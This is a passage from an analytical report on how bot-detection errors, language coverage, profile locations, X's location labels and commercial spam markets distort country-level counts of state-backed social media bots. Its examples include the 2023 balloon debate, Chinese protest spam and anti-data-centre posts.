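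Gallwitz and Kreil examined a sample of 121 of the 197,971 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots using Botometer. They found 116 humans and five automated accounts, all harmless. Almost all of the flagged accounts were therefore human, but the false positive rate was only about 4%, because Botometer had flagged 3.9% of the 5.1 million accounts in the study.

Their other check comes much closer to 55%. They examined 109 of the German party followers who had scored above 0.76 and found no bots. Since Botometer had put 51.8% of all followers above that cut-off, it must have misclassified about half of the humans. But more than 20% of the mislabelled accounts had posted only one tweet, and long inactivity seemed to be another main cause of the errors. Everyone in the balloon data had recently tweeted about the balloon, so dormant accounts can't have been common there. Gallwitz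 and Kreil give the same explanation for the low rate in the vaccine data.

Reading an account's posts may not expose a well-disguised bot, so some accounts that these checks classed as human may have been bots. The checks also tested Botometer, not BotHunter. On this evidence, detector error could have made the gap in the balloon data look considerably larger or smaller than it was, but it could have created the whole gap only if the errors were extreme and very uneven between the countries.

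Checking a small sample of the flagged accounts by hand could have shown whether such a failure occurred. If the false positive rate in the Chinese group was 55%, about 62% of its 5,328 flagged accounts are human. If it was 15%, only 7% are. A random sample of 50 would contain about 31 humans in the first case and about three or four in the second. A precise correction would need a larger sample. Edwards and colleagues' example, on HIV tests, used only 32 people known to be HIV-negative, and its corrected estimate of 2.4% had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

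Researchers on both sides of the bot-detection debate recommend such checks. Beskow and Carley labelled 200 accounts by hand and advise choosing a cut-off for each dataset. *Social Bots* (2023), a practical guide, recommends labelling accounts from the setting under study and repeating the analysis with several cut-offs. *Opinion manipulation on Farsi Twitter* (2023) did much of this for Farsi, using 1,163 hand-labelled accounts to test Botometer and set the cut-offs.

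### Why the errors differ between countries

Language is the most obvious reason that errors in bot detection differ between countries. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, notes that many models for other languages still rely on classifiers trained on English. Botometer's universal score ignores the language of the posts, so it misses any evidence in the text. In a test on Arabic accounts, *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (2019) found that Botometer gave obvious humans scores above zero and likely bots scores well below the maximum. With such scores, a low cut-off would count too many Arabic bots and a high one too few, so poor language coverage can lower a country's measured share of bots as well as raise it.

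Detection errors also depend on how people use the platform. The Arabic study found that Botometer gave high bot scores to humans who had posted little, and Gallwitz and Kreil found the same in Germany. People who need a VPN to reach Twitter may well post rarely or in bursts. Ng and Carley acknowledge that BotHunter also flags some people who simply tweet and retweet a lot. If a dispute makes more people in one country do that, the country's measured bot share will rise.

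News accounts are another possible cause, since they post headlines at all hours and rarely chat. Botometer flagged 17.7% of Reuters journalists as well as the dpa staff. Much of the material from China in Beskow and Carley's pandemic data came from state media, so a detector that mistakes newsrooms for bots could overcount bots in China in particular. In the balloon data, however, this effect looks small. Without the accounts that Ng and Carley classed as News Bots, the Chinese share would be 62.7% and the American share 33.4%. But their method would have missed journalists who don't have "news" in their profile and who post more than headlines.

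Hand-labelling does not remove all of these differences, because human labellers make mistakes too. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to label an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. That could be a serious problem if Americans were labelling accounts that defend Beijing. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 49 native English speakers had an F1 score of 0.516 at spotting bots, compared with 0.153 for 37 non-native speakers.

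### Thai bots and a detector that had not learned Thai

The inventory labelled 59.5% of the accounts writing in Thai as bots, 37.5% in Latvian, 28.9% in Greek and 28.3% in Japanese, but only 14.7% in English. Its detector, Multilingual BotBuster, was Ng and Carley's attempt to extend bot detection beyond English. They took three hand-labelled datasets, which they describe as English, and used Google Translate to translate the tweets into Chinese, Russian and Arabic. The detector's accuracy averaged about 83% across these four languages.

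Ng and Carley did not test the bot detector on Thai, Latvian, Greek or Japanese. It could handle those languages only through the pretrained language model it was built on, and Google's documentation does not list Thai among the languages covered by the version they chose. Even in Chinese, Russian and Arabic, the training data contained machine translations of tweets by the same accounts, many of them about company shares, rather than posts by local bots. Ng and Carley looked over a 1% sample of the final labels but report no error rates for individual languages.

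If the true Thai share were 14.7%, the figure reported for English, the detector would have to misclassify about 55% of Thai-speaking humans as bots, again assuming that it catches 85% of bots. Explaining away the balloon gap would require the same error rate, but that rate is much more plausible here. The balloon tweets were all in English, the language BotHunter was designed for, whereas Multilingual BotBuster may have barely been able to use the Thai text. Thai Twitter may still have had a larger share of bots than English Twitter in 2021, but the 59.5% is not evidence of that without a few hundred hand-labelled Thai accounts to check the detector against.

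### Accounts run by language models

Older bots are detectable because they post the same text many times, retweet constantly and keep to a schedule. Ng and Carley name frequent retweeting and regular timing as the kind of signs that detectors pick up. A language model can write a new post every time, reply to what somebody has just said and invent a consistent personality. An AI agent, a language model that can operate software by itself, can also vary when it posts. Detectors give such accounts human-looking scores.

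In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported on networks of this kind. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, *China, Iran, Israeli groups weaponize AI* (2026), the agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political information. US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the networks to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private firms in Israel. Kyle Crichton, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the newspaper that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user".

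One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 such accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. The company denies running influence campaigns and says it was doing defensive research. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said it had bought 10,000 accounts, only about 1,000 of which worked, and that the agents' comments had not boosted engagement much. The agents used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download, so an account's use of Chinese software does not show that it has a Chinese sponsor.

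Language models lower the detection rate in the correction formula, and they may lower it more in some countries than in others. Suppose two countries each have a true bot share of 30% and a false positive rate of 15%. In the first, operators use old software and the detector catches 85% of the bots. In the second, they use AI agents and it catches 20%. The observed shares would be 36% and 16.5%, so the country with the more advanced operation would appear to have fewer bots.

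Newer detectors are meant to close this gap. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which combines the meaning of an account's posts with its behaviour, outperformed 11 earlier methods on two datasets of accounts driven by language models. It is unclear how well that result carries over to real campaigns. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) reports that there is no public, manually labelled dataset of confirmed AI-run accounts, and its own tests had to use English tweets from 2017 and 2018 and simulated attackers. Looking for machine-written text instead brings back the language problem, since several of the detectors that *MultiSocial* (2024) tested on social media posts in many languages did significantly better on English than on the other languages combined.

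## What an account's stated or displayed location reveals

Most studies that count bots by country take each account's country from the location field on its public profile. Users can type anything into this field or leave it blank. X (formerly Twitter) describes it on the help page *How to change your country settings* as "completely optional" and "your place to express yourself and show the world who you are". X also keeps a country setting for every account, but this setting is private and defaults to the United States when X can't work out where the user is.

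### How profile text becomes a country

Nominatim, which turned profile text into countries in the balloon study, can match a joke to a real place. When Linvill, Warren and colleagues (2024) used it in *Where Do Trolls Say They Are?*, it matched "Hell" to the small town of that name in Michigan. They checked many of the results by hand and made about 3,000 corrections, most of them to entries that were not places at all. Their final data had 24,430 accounts that named a country or somewhere inside one, or about eight for every correction. Without such checks, jokes in English will probably add accounts mostly to English-speaking countries. Even when a profile names a real place, such as "Antarctica", the researcher still has to decide whether to believe it.

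Stated locations also change, and X shows only the current entry, with no public history of earlier ones (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026, *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*). An account that listed Boston during a dispute and Berlin afterwards will count as German if the researcher downloads the profiles after the change.

The location box usually contains nothing useful. Linvill and colleagues cite earlier research in which nearly 40% of Twitter users left it empty and only 30% entered anything meaningful, and other work that found large differences between nationalities. A map of claimed locations therefore covers a minority of accounts, and the share it covers varies by country.

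### Where state-backed accounts claimed to be

From 2018 to 2021, Twitter published data on accounts it had removed and attributed to governments. Linvill and colleagues used this archive to compare each account's claimed country with its directing country, the country to which Twitter attributed the campaign. Their data covered 87,437 accounts from 20 directing countries.

Of these, 63,007 (72%) claimed no country, nearly always because the location field was blank. Another 12,876 (14.7%) claimed the directing country, and 11,554 (13.2%) claimed a different one. The most common claim was the United States, with 4,044 accounts, and 688 accounts claimed Yemen, although Twitter had attributed none of the campaigns to either country.

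More than half of the accounts directed from Russia, Bangladesh and Armenia claimed to be in a particular country, compared with less than 10% of those directed from China, Tanzania and Thailand. All the Armenian accounts that made such a claim named a foreign country.

The target audience also mattered. The researchers used Twitter's descriptions to separate campaigns aimed mainly abroad from those aimed at least partly at the directing country's own people. The first three rows of the table come from the study, and the last three are calculated by multiplication.

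| | Aimed at home, or at both | Aimed mainly abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 42,987 | 44,450 |
| Claimed any country | 35% | 20% |
| Of those claims, share naming the directing country | 72% | 24% |
| Would appear under the directing country on a map | 25% | 5% |
| Would appear under another country | 10% | 15% |
| Would not appear at all | 65% | 80% |

International disputes are mostly the business of campaigns aimed abroad. For those campaigns the share that a map of claimed locations would place under the sponsor is

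0.20 × 0.24 = 0.048,

or about 5%. For every such account, three more would appear under somebody else's country and raise the number of suspicious accounts there. If a foreign government were running a large operation in the balloon debate, the first place to look for it would have been the American row of the table.

This also changes how the Chinese row looks. It has about 2,200 more bots than the rate elsewhere would predict. If all of these extra bots belonged to a hidden Chinese state operation whose accounts filled in the location box as rarely as those in the archive, where fewer than a tenth named any country, the whole operation would have had more than 22,000 accounts. That is nearly half the number of bots in the dataset. An operation of that size is conceivable, since China has run operations with many thousands of accounts. But accounts in those operations don't typically give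 their location as Beijing, so a surplus of accounts that do is weak evidence of a state operation.

According to Linvill and colleagues, whether operators claim a location depends partly on the benefits and risks. A false location can make an account more persuasive to the people who live there. It can also expose the account, because the platform can compare it with the account's real connection and because locals notice mistakes. Consistent with this, campaigns outside China that tried to promote ideas claimed a country slightly more often (54%) than those that tried to discredit or hinder (47%). Accounts that claimed a country also tended to have more followers and fuller profiles.

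A blank location field is almost no help in judging whether an account is state-backed. About 72% of the state-backed accounts had no usable location, compared with about 70% of accounts in the research on ordinary users, so the likelihood ratio is 0.72 / 0.70, or 1.03.

### How far the 5% can be trusted

The 5% averages governments with opposite habits, so it should not be applied to any one of them. After allowing for language, accounts in campaigns aimed abroad were 12 percentage points less likely to claim a country than those in domestic campaigns. Among accounts directed by the same country, the difference shrank to half a point. The gap between 35% and 20% therefore comes mostly from which governments ran the foreign campaigns. China's huge number of nearly blank profiles accounts for much of it. A Russian operation would give researchers far more claimed locations to map, though many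 would be false.

Linvill and colleagues coded Hong Kong as foreign to China because the city was largely independent while most of the accounts aimed at it were active. On a map that includes Hong Kong in China, those accounts would appear in their sponsor's country. Bailey and Howard counted 31,347 Chinese accounts across Twitter and Meta's platforms, so fewer than about 3,100 Chinese accounts can have claimed any country. Even if all of them had claimed Hong Kong, counting it as part of China would have raised the 5% only to about 12%.

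The archive itself is a harder problem because Twitter never explained how it found the accounts or chose which campaigns to publish. It made documented mistakes about which accounts to include and which country was responsible. It may also have caught some accounts because their claimed location didn't match where they connected from. If so, the archive contains too many false locations, and the true share of accounts listed under the sponsor's country is higher than 5%. Nobody outside the company can say how much higher, and the last release is from December 2021.

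### X's location label

Since 22 November 2025, X has displayed its own estimate of where an account is. Clicking on the joining date opens a panel called "About this account", which gives a country or region, how many times the username has changed and how the account connects, such as "Nigeria App Store". X infers the place "based on your aggregated IP addresses", according to help text quoted by Social Media Today. An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection. Unlike profile text, the label is an estimate of the operating location.

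X users can show a region instead of a country but can't switch the location label off. Human Rights Watch warned in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) that this could endanger journalists and activists who have fled their countries. These people have good reasons to use a VPN, which makes the label wrong. When an account seems to use a VPN, X adds a note that the location may not be accurate.

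The first days went badly. X had relied on an old database that gave many accounts the wrong place, and it quickly withdrew the part of the panel that showed where an account was created. Some of the errors reveal how the estimate works:

- Three NBC journalists appeared in places that they had recently visited, as Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) reported.
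- The British Columbia New Democratic Party appeared in the United States. A spokesperson told Lethbridge News Now that it published through a content management system, and X had picked up that system's address.
- The broadcaster Euronews appeared first in the United States and then in France, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *'Based in Russia'*.
- Several Russian war bloggers who post from inside Russia appeared in Ireland, and X warned that one of them might be using a VPN.

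Philipp Darius, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a cluster of accounts in one country may only reflect the presence of a large VPN provider. Russia blocks many social media platforms, so Russians who want to use them have to connect through another country. An analyst who mapped pro-Russian accounts by X's location label could therefore find a surprising number in Ireland only because the VPN servers are there.

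People inferred foreign influence from the labels anyway. Harman Bhangu, a Conservative member of British Columbia's legislature, took the "United States" label on an account associated with anti-logging protests in the province to mean that foreign activists were shaping the debate. St. Denis (2025), in *How a Flawed X Feature Sparked False Political Accusations*, found that the screenshot Bhangu shared left out X's warning symbol. Somebody also spread a story that the US Department of Homeland Security ran its account from Israel, but X displays no location for official government accounts.

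### What the labels exposed

The label made errors, but it did identify accounts whose stated identity seemed inconsistent with their location. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) listed an account called @American that appeared to be in Pakistan, and several supposed Trump-supporting women who appeared to be in Thailand. A fan account of Ivanka Trump with nearly a million followers turned out to be in Nigeria. The Insider, an investigative outlet, described a group of pro-Trump bots that X's data placed in Vietnam, almost all of which gave Boston as their home. A map of claimed locations would place almost all of those bots in Massachusetts.

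The day after Axios's report, Fortune (2025) noted that there was no evidence linking these accounts to foreign state actors. Darren Linvill, the first-named researcher on the archive study, told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that most were probably run by people making money from American audiences. Emerson Brooking, of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, worried that people would use the labels as an excuse to dismiss any account they disagreed with.

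Linvill did find a use for the location labels. His team had long suspected that some accounts posing as British supporters of Scottish independence were Iranian, and the panel of one now read "Connected via Iran Android App". That label strongly supports a suspicion that already has other evidence behind it. Starting with the label is much riskier, because many more accounts could be wrongly suspected.

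### Testing the label on thousands of accounts

Chuai and colleagues started with about 2.9 million accounts whose profiles earlier projects had saved before X introduced its location labels. They used a language model to pick out the 261,250 whose profiles claimed to be in the United States and mentioned American politics. They then collected X's labels and compared the 4,100 eligible accounts whose label contradicted the claim with 4,100 randomly chosen accounts whose label matched it.

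The number of contradictions that are mistakes depends on how accurate the label is. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, first promised an accuracy of "nearly 99.99%" and then claimed "nearly 99.9%". If all 261,250 accounts had a label and nearly all were really American, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 26 false contradictions among the 4,100, and one in 1,000 would produce about 260. An error rate of one in 100 would produce about 2,600, which would mean that most of the apparent impostors were Americans. X has not published its method, so outsiders can't tell which of these error rates is closest to the real one.

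Some contradictions are not errors, since the 4,100 included 38 accounts in Puerto Rico and three in the US Virgin Islands, American territories that X labels separately. Other accounts will belong to Americans who live abroad. The researchers stress that a mismatch does not prove deceit.

The study did find good indirect evidence that many of the accounts were misrepresenting themselves. Over the 14 weeks after the launch, the mismatched accounts posted 13.1% less than they would have if they had followed the matched accounts' trend. Posting fell by 29.2% among accounts that X placed in Africa and 24.4% among those in Asia, but did not detectably fall among those in Europe, where a real American is more likely to have moved. Someone with a false persona has much more reason than an expatriate to post less when X displays the correct country.

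These accounts' posts from before the launch fit fraud at least as well as foreign propaganda. The accounts published more scam-related, cryptocurrency-related and misleading content than the matched accounts, and leaned no further to the left or the right. They were also less likely to have a blue tick, which marks a paid subscription. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, by contrast, found blue ticks on most of the accounts with contradictory locations that they examined. The difference is probably because the journalists mostly looked at large or conspicuous accounts, which is also a reason not to generalise from the examples that made the news.

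TechyGeeksHome's *How to Block or Hide X (Twitter) Accounts by Country* (2026) reported in October that X showed where every account is based but offered no way to filter accounts by country. Users can choose to show only a region, which limits what researchers can do with the location label. "Africa" was among the five most common labels in Chuai and colleagues' mismatched group, behind Nigeria, Canada and the United Kingdom, and an account with that label cannot be counted in any country's bot share.

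The label could still improve a study like the one on the balloon. Researchers could calculate each country's bot share twice, by claimed location and by label, and examine the accounts whose country changed. They would have to allow for operators adapting to the label. Darius expected more operators to route their traffic through the United States, and The Insider reported that one pro-Trump account had posted in Chinese, although X's data linked it only to the United States.

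### What a correct location would leave open

An accurate location label may not show who directs an account. In March 2020 Facebook and Twitter removed a network of accounts run by people in Ghana and Nigeria. The network was aimed mainly at Americans, and many of its posts concerned race and civil rights in the United States. Facebook said the local operators, some of them unwittingly, had worked on behalf of individuals in Russia. It linked the network to a Ghanaian non-profit organisation and to people with past ties to the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company whose staff had posed as Americans around the 2016 election. Twitter said it could reliably associate the accounts with Russia.

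A perfectly accurate location label would have read "Ghana" or "Nigeria". An analyst who relied on it alone would probably have suspected Ghanaians earning money from American outrage, or perhaps a campaign by Ghana's own government, and would have been wrong either way. To outsiders, who lack the companies' internal data, the accounts would have looked much like the Nigerian fan account of Ivanka Trump. The Cipher Brief (2025) likewise does not consider X's location panel a shortcut to attributing an operation to a state.

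Knowing the sponsor's country did not establish that its government was behind the accounts either. Facebook's statement referred to individuals in Russia, and the Internet Research Agency was a private company, although researchers generally regard it as a tool of the Russian state. To call the Ghanaian accounts state-sponsored in the sense used here, an analyst would need evidence that a government body paid for or directed them.

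The absence of a country's label is also hard to interpret. Only one of the 4,100 mismatched accounts in Chuai and colleagues' study had the label "Russian Federation". That could mean that few Russians were posing as politically engaged Americans, but it could equally mean that those who did used VPNs, which people in Russia need to reach X, or showed only a region, or paid someone in another country to post for them.

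## Commercial reasons for bots to gather in some countries

Accounts run to make money, as the Nigerian fan account of Ivanka Trump probably was, are likely far more common than accounts that serve a government. They also cluster in particular countries, because labour and phone numbers are cheaper in some places and because spammers target the words that people search for.

### Payment for attention

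X shares advertising revenue with accounts that get a lot of views, likes and replies, and it sells the blue tick without a real identity check. In *On the Internet No One Knows You're a "MAGA patriot" in Lagos*, Renée DiResta describes how people abroad make money from this by picking a username such as "AntiWokeMom1776", claiming to live in Texas, buying a tick and posting about immigrants and vaccines all day.

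This work suits people in countries with low wages. If an account earns $60 a month and takes 20 hours a month to run, it pays $3 an hour, which few Americans would accept but is decent pay in much of Nigeria or Pakistan. But they benefit from having an American audience. Linvill told NPR that an influencer who seems to be in the United States can earn more than a Russian or Indian one.

X's location labels fit this explanation. Besides the accounts in Pakistan and Nigeria, Michigan Public listed Doge Designer, an account in India that praises Elon Musk to 1.7 million followers, and a Barron Trump fan account in Eastern Europe with more than half a million followers. Neither claimed to be American. A location label can't prove a motive, and DiResta cautioned that most influencers in American politics are real people who live in the United States.

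People were making money from political posts before X began paying its users. In 2016, teenagers in Veles, a town in Macedonia, built websites full of adverts and posted links to them in Facebook groups. According to DiResta, they first tried stories about Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton, then moved to pro-Trump stories because those brought in far more clicks. They didn't care about the politics, but anyone who saw only a stream of posts from one small country in favour of one American candidate could easily have suspected an influence campaign.

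On a map of where accounts are run from, these accounts add to the totals of countries where wages are low and many people write English. India, Nigeria and Pakistan will therefore tend to stand out in English-language arguments even when their governments are not involved. A detector may label the accounts bots even if a person writes every post, because the trade rewards constant posting and BotHunter sometimes flags people who post constantly.

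X first paid users in July 2023, so those payments can't explain the balloon data from February 2023 or India's high bot share among pro-Russian posts in 2022. But people could have posted about either subject to bring readers to websites full of adverts. Counting the accounts in those datasets that linked to such sites would be one way to check.

### The price of a fake account

Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Vendors get round this with farms of thousands of SIM cards, and sell the codes in bulk. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), the research behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

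The researchers found 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. A script collects prices and stock from a few of these every day. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the number in use at any one time as four, and COTSI's *Methodology* gives it as five. The index then averages the prices, giving more weight to offers with more codes in stock.

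The first two columns below come from the index and cover the year to July 2025. The third is $1,000 divided by the price. The last is calculated as if 10,000 people in each country were arguing about something and every code became an active bot in the argument.

| Country of the phone number | Average price of a code | Codes for $1,000 | Resulting bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 203 | 2% |
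| Australia | $3.24 | 309 | 3% |
| United States | $0.26 | 3,846 | 28% |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Russia | $0.08 | 12,500 | 56% |

The same budget produces a bot share of 2% in one country and 56% in another. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID.

When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and more than 90% with another, largely because platforms have learned to block virtual phone numbers. A buyer who has to pay for failed attempts would spend almost five times the list price on each working account from the first provider. This difference between the two providers is larger than the difference between American and Russian prices.

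Cheap phone numbers in a country don't necessarily lead researchers to count more bots there, because someone who buys a British number can still enter "Tokyo" in the profile. But SIM farms also route web traffic through mobile networks to disguise its origin, so a location label based on internet addresses could show the farm's country. On Telegram and WhatsApp, other users can see the phone number, so an account aimed at Brazilians needs a Brazilian one.

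This probably explains why prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the 30 days before the 61 national elections the researchers examined. They found no such link on platforms like Facebook and Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily be used in another. The researchers suspect influence operations, which is reasonable, but a domestic party or a marketing firm would push up prices in the same way as a foreign government.

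Laws also affect which countries' numbers vendors sell. After Russia banned the registration of accounts for third parties, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, though some still operate from Russia and sell numbers from other countries. An analyst who saw fewer new fake accounts with Russian numbers that autumn might have concluded that the Kremlin had cut back on bots.

The customers are unevenly spread too. In spring 2023, China was the largest source of visitors to the busiest vendor, and Russia was the largest source for the second busiest. A map of where people operate fake accounts would therefore show many in China and Russia even if neither government bought any. Anton Dek, one of the researchers, said that state actors are hard to see in this market because they often use their own infrastructure, though he suspects they outsource some of the work to smaller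 sellers.

### Spam in searches for Chinese cities

On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, in western China, killed ten people. Many people blamed pandemic restrictions for trapping the victims, and protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. People who searched Twitter for the cities' Chinese names found page after page of adverts for escorts, pornography and gambling.

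Many observers suspected the Chinese government. The Washington Post's *Twitter grapples with Chinese spam obscuring news of protests* (2022) reported that researchers thought the spam was meant to reduce the flow of news, and that some of the accounts had been dormant for months or years. Alex Stamos, then director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of social media, wrote that one analysis pointed to "an intentional attack", though the person who did it had called it "quick and dirty", according to ABC 17 News. The detection company Cyabra scanned four city hashtags, judged 24% of the profiles inauthentic and reported that all the bots were in China. That location is consistent with a government operation, but also with escort agencies in China looking for local customers.

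NPR's *Twitter bots surfaced during Chinese protests. Who's behind them remains a mystery* (2022) gave more careful numbers. Its reporters found over 3,500 accounts that tweeted more than 72 times a day and mentioned China's three largest cities. The number of these accounts that were active peaked on 28 November, at the height of the protests, and later fell.

In *Content Moderation Survivor Bias*, the Stanford Internet Observatory then asked whether the spam had risen at all. It noted that a platform takes days to find and delete spam, so a search of past posts returns mostly what the platform has not yet removed. If spammers posted 50,000 tweets every day and Twitter deleted a fifth of the remaining ones each day, a search today would find 50,000 spam tweets from today, 40,000 from yesterday and about 10,500 from a week ago. Spam would seem to have grown almost fivefold in a week, although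 the number posted each day had not changed.

To test this, the Observatory searched for the Chinese names of 39 cities several times:

| Search began | Period searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | 21 to 29 November | Sharp peaks on the 27th and 28th, mostly spam |
| 30 November | 15 to 30 November | Plenty of spam well before the fire, and a much lower peak on the 28th |
| 4 December | 29 November to 4 December | A new rise towards the day of the search, higher than the November peaks |
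| 8 December | 23 to 28 November | The peak on the 28th cut almost in half |

The apparent surge in spam moved with the date of the search, as it would if deletion were producing it. The rest of the rise on 27 November followed the number of retweets, which came mostly from real people because the spammers did not retweet. The third search is harder to interpret because more spam and slower deletion would produce the same result, and the Observatory thought both were likely. Either way, the spam was still heavy after the protests had mostly ended, which is hard to reconcile with an effort to hide them.

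The Observatory had also expected to find spammers exploiting popular hashtags, but it found no strong evidence of this. Search results for the city names were already full of adverts because Chinese speakers search for those names all the time, and the protests brought a new, politically interested audience to the same searches.

None of this identifies the people behind the accounts, but reporters contacted some of them. Vicky Xu, a *New York Times* journalist (@veryvickyxu), spoke to people at two escort services. Both said they bought advertising on Twitter, and one denied any connection with the government. An advertising business sent her a price list that offered 200 bots, each tweeting at least 150 times a day, for about $1,400 a month. At 150 tweets a day each, the bots would post 900,000 tweets a month, at about $1.56 per thousand. Her newspaper found the spam in searches for Chinese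 cities with and without protests, and for foreign cities. Semafor's *Twitter's Chinese "sex bots" may just be sex bots* (2022) reported that a seller, when contacted, asked where in Beijing the client was. By then Stamos had acknowledged that Twitter's ability to fight spam outside English might be collapsing.

There were still arguments for government involvement. NPR reported that many of the escort accounts dated from September and October 2022, just before or during a Communist Party congress, and Kenton Thibaut of the Digital Forensic Research Lab suggested that somebody might have prepared them in case of unrest. The Observatory answers that spammers constantly open new accounts to replace the ones they lose. Linvill told NPR that he would bet there was some government activity in the data, but that separating it out was very hard.

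Spam also filled search results on a day without protests. On 13 May 2024, Australia's public broadcaster ran a story about a Chinese spy, and people who searched X for "Australia" in Chinese found mostly spam. DFRLab followed the links and reached gambling sites that seemed to work (*Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community*, 2024). The bots used the names of places with popular sports teams. Accounts that advertised betting never advertised sexual services, and vice versa, which suggests several separate businesses. The lab concluded that the 2022 spammers had also been trying to sell something.

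### X's claim about millions of accounts

On 30 January 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, took the opposite view. He wrote that the Chinese government "floods X search results with porn whenever there is political unrest" and had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts registered before he restricted sign-ups. The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* notes that he made the claim in a reply to a post. X did not publish any data, identify any accounts or explain how it arrived at the figure.

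X has connection data that the Stanford researchers lacked. In 2019 Twitter said that some accounts in a Chinese state-backed network had connected from unblocked IP addresses in mainland China, which ordinary people there can't normally do. Similar data on the spam accounts would be strong evidence that a government is behind them. The news site Domino Theory found accounts that X labelled as based in China, and they mostly repeated Communist Party messages. But it searched for political subjects, so its results are not evidence of who runs the pornography accounts.

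The size of the pool also does little to show whether a government is behind it. At X's average price of ten cents a code, 5 to 10 million accounts would cost $500,000 to $1 million, which a large spam business could afford. But even 5 million accounts is more than a hundred times the 44,000 that one seller examined by DFRLab had in stock.

X could settle much of the argument by publishing a daily count of this spam since 2022, including deleted posts. If the spam rose during each episode of unrest and not in between, that would strongly support Bier's explanation. For now, the published evidence for November 2022 points mainly to commerce, and for later episodes there is little evidence beyond what an executive with access to the data has said.

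### The 200,000 accounts and the 200

X's next disclosure, on 27 August 2026, was about the suspected Chinese accounts that had posted against American data centres. Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* quotes the company's statement. X had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, and judged that 200 of them could distort a genuine debate about AI and energy in the United States. Some claimed that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and others posted AI-generated cartoons of operators getting rich at the public's expense.

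Those 200 accounts are one in a thousand of the 200,000, and X did not explain what the other 199,800 were doing. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta complained that politicians were already claiming that 200,000 Chinese accounts, rather than 200, were manufacturing opposition to data centres.

Linvill searched a Clemson University archive of suspended accounts for the posts, using a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) quotes him as saying in June of Chinese activity on the subject, "We haven't found much." Opposition to data centres clearly did not depend on that activity. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center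 rage* (2026) cites an August survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new ones in their area, up 12 points since early spring.

So few accounts would hardly change a bot count. Another 200 bots that claimed to be in China would have raised the Chinese bot share in the balloon debate from 64.0% to 64.9%.

The other 199,800 accounts could have been ordinary spam, with the data centre posts as a small side job. They could also have been a reserve for boosting other accounts. There is a precedent for this in Hong Kong, where Twitter tied 936 accounts to a Chinese state-backed operation and said that a spam network of 200,000 accounts had helped to spread their messages (Fortune, 2019).

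### Private companies with government clients

The best evidence about who was behind the data centre posts comes from OpenAI, whose chatbot, ChatGPT, the operators used. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concludes that they probably worked in the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Linvill told Business Insider that the two disclosures were "very, very clearly connected". Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, advised some caution because all the reports he had seen on this subject came from technology companies with an interest in data centres.

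If OpenAI is right, the operators were in business and may also have been working for the state. The arrangement is common. *How China Uses Contractors to Spread Propaganda on Facebook and Twitter* (Xiao, Mozur and Beltran, 2021) draws on documents that show Chinese officials hiring private businesses for this kind of work. Semafor notes that officials in Shanghai invited bids in May 2021 for a contract to create fake accounts. But a company with government clients may have other clients too, and OpenAI does not identify a government body that ordered the data centre posts, so the campaign can't be called state-sponsored with confidence.

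State operations and ordinary spammers also buy accounts from the same sellers. In 2024 bots sent death threats to Vicky Xu, who had led a report on forced labour in Xinjiang and later worked on the Twitter spam. The DFRLab found that several of the bots had accidentally posted a link to the vendor that probably supplied them, at less than fifty cents an account. It thought the campaign was likely to be state-backed. Zhang (2026) reports in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* that Graphika, a social network analysis firm, traced part of a Chinese state-linked operation to an account seller in Bangladesh.

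### Signs of a commercial motive

Because the suppliers overlap, the accounts' own features are a poor guide to the motive. The Washington Post and NPR both reported that dormant accounts suddenly became active in 2022, and NPR also noted that many accounts were new. The Observatory regards both patterns as normal for commercial spam, so they barely help distinguish the two explanations. The content of the accounts' posts is more informative.

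The clearest sign of a commercial motive is a link that earns money, such as one to a casino site that takes bets or an escort agency that answers messages. The data centre posts linked to local news about an electricity auction. Those links earned the operators nothing, and accounts with no engagement can't collect advertising revenue either. That makes a paying client more likely, though an operator might also post news stories to make new accounts look natural before selling them.

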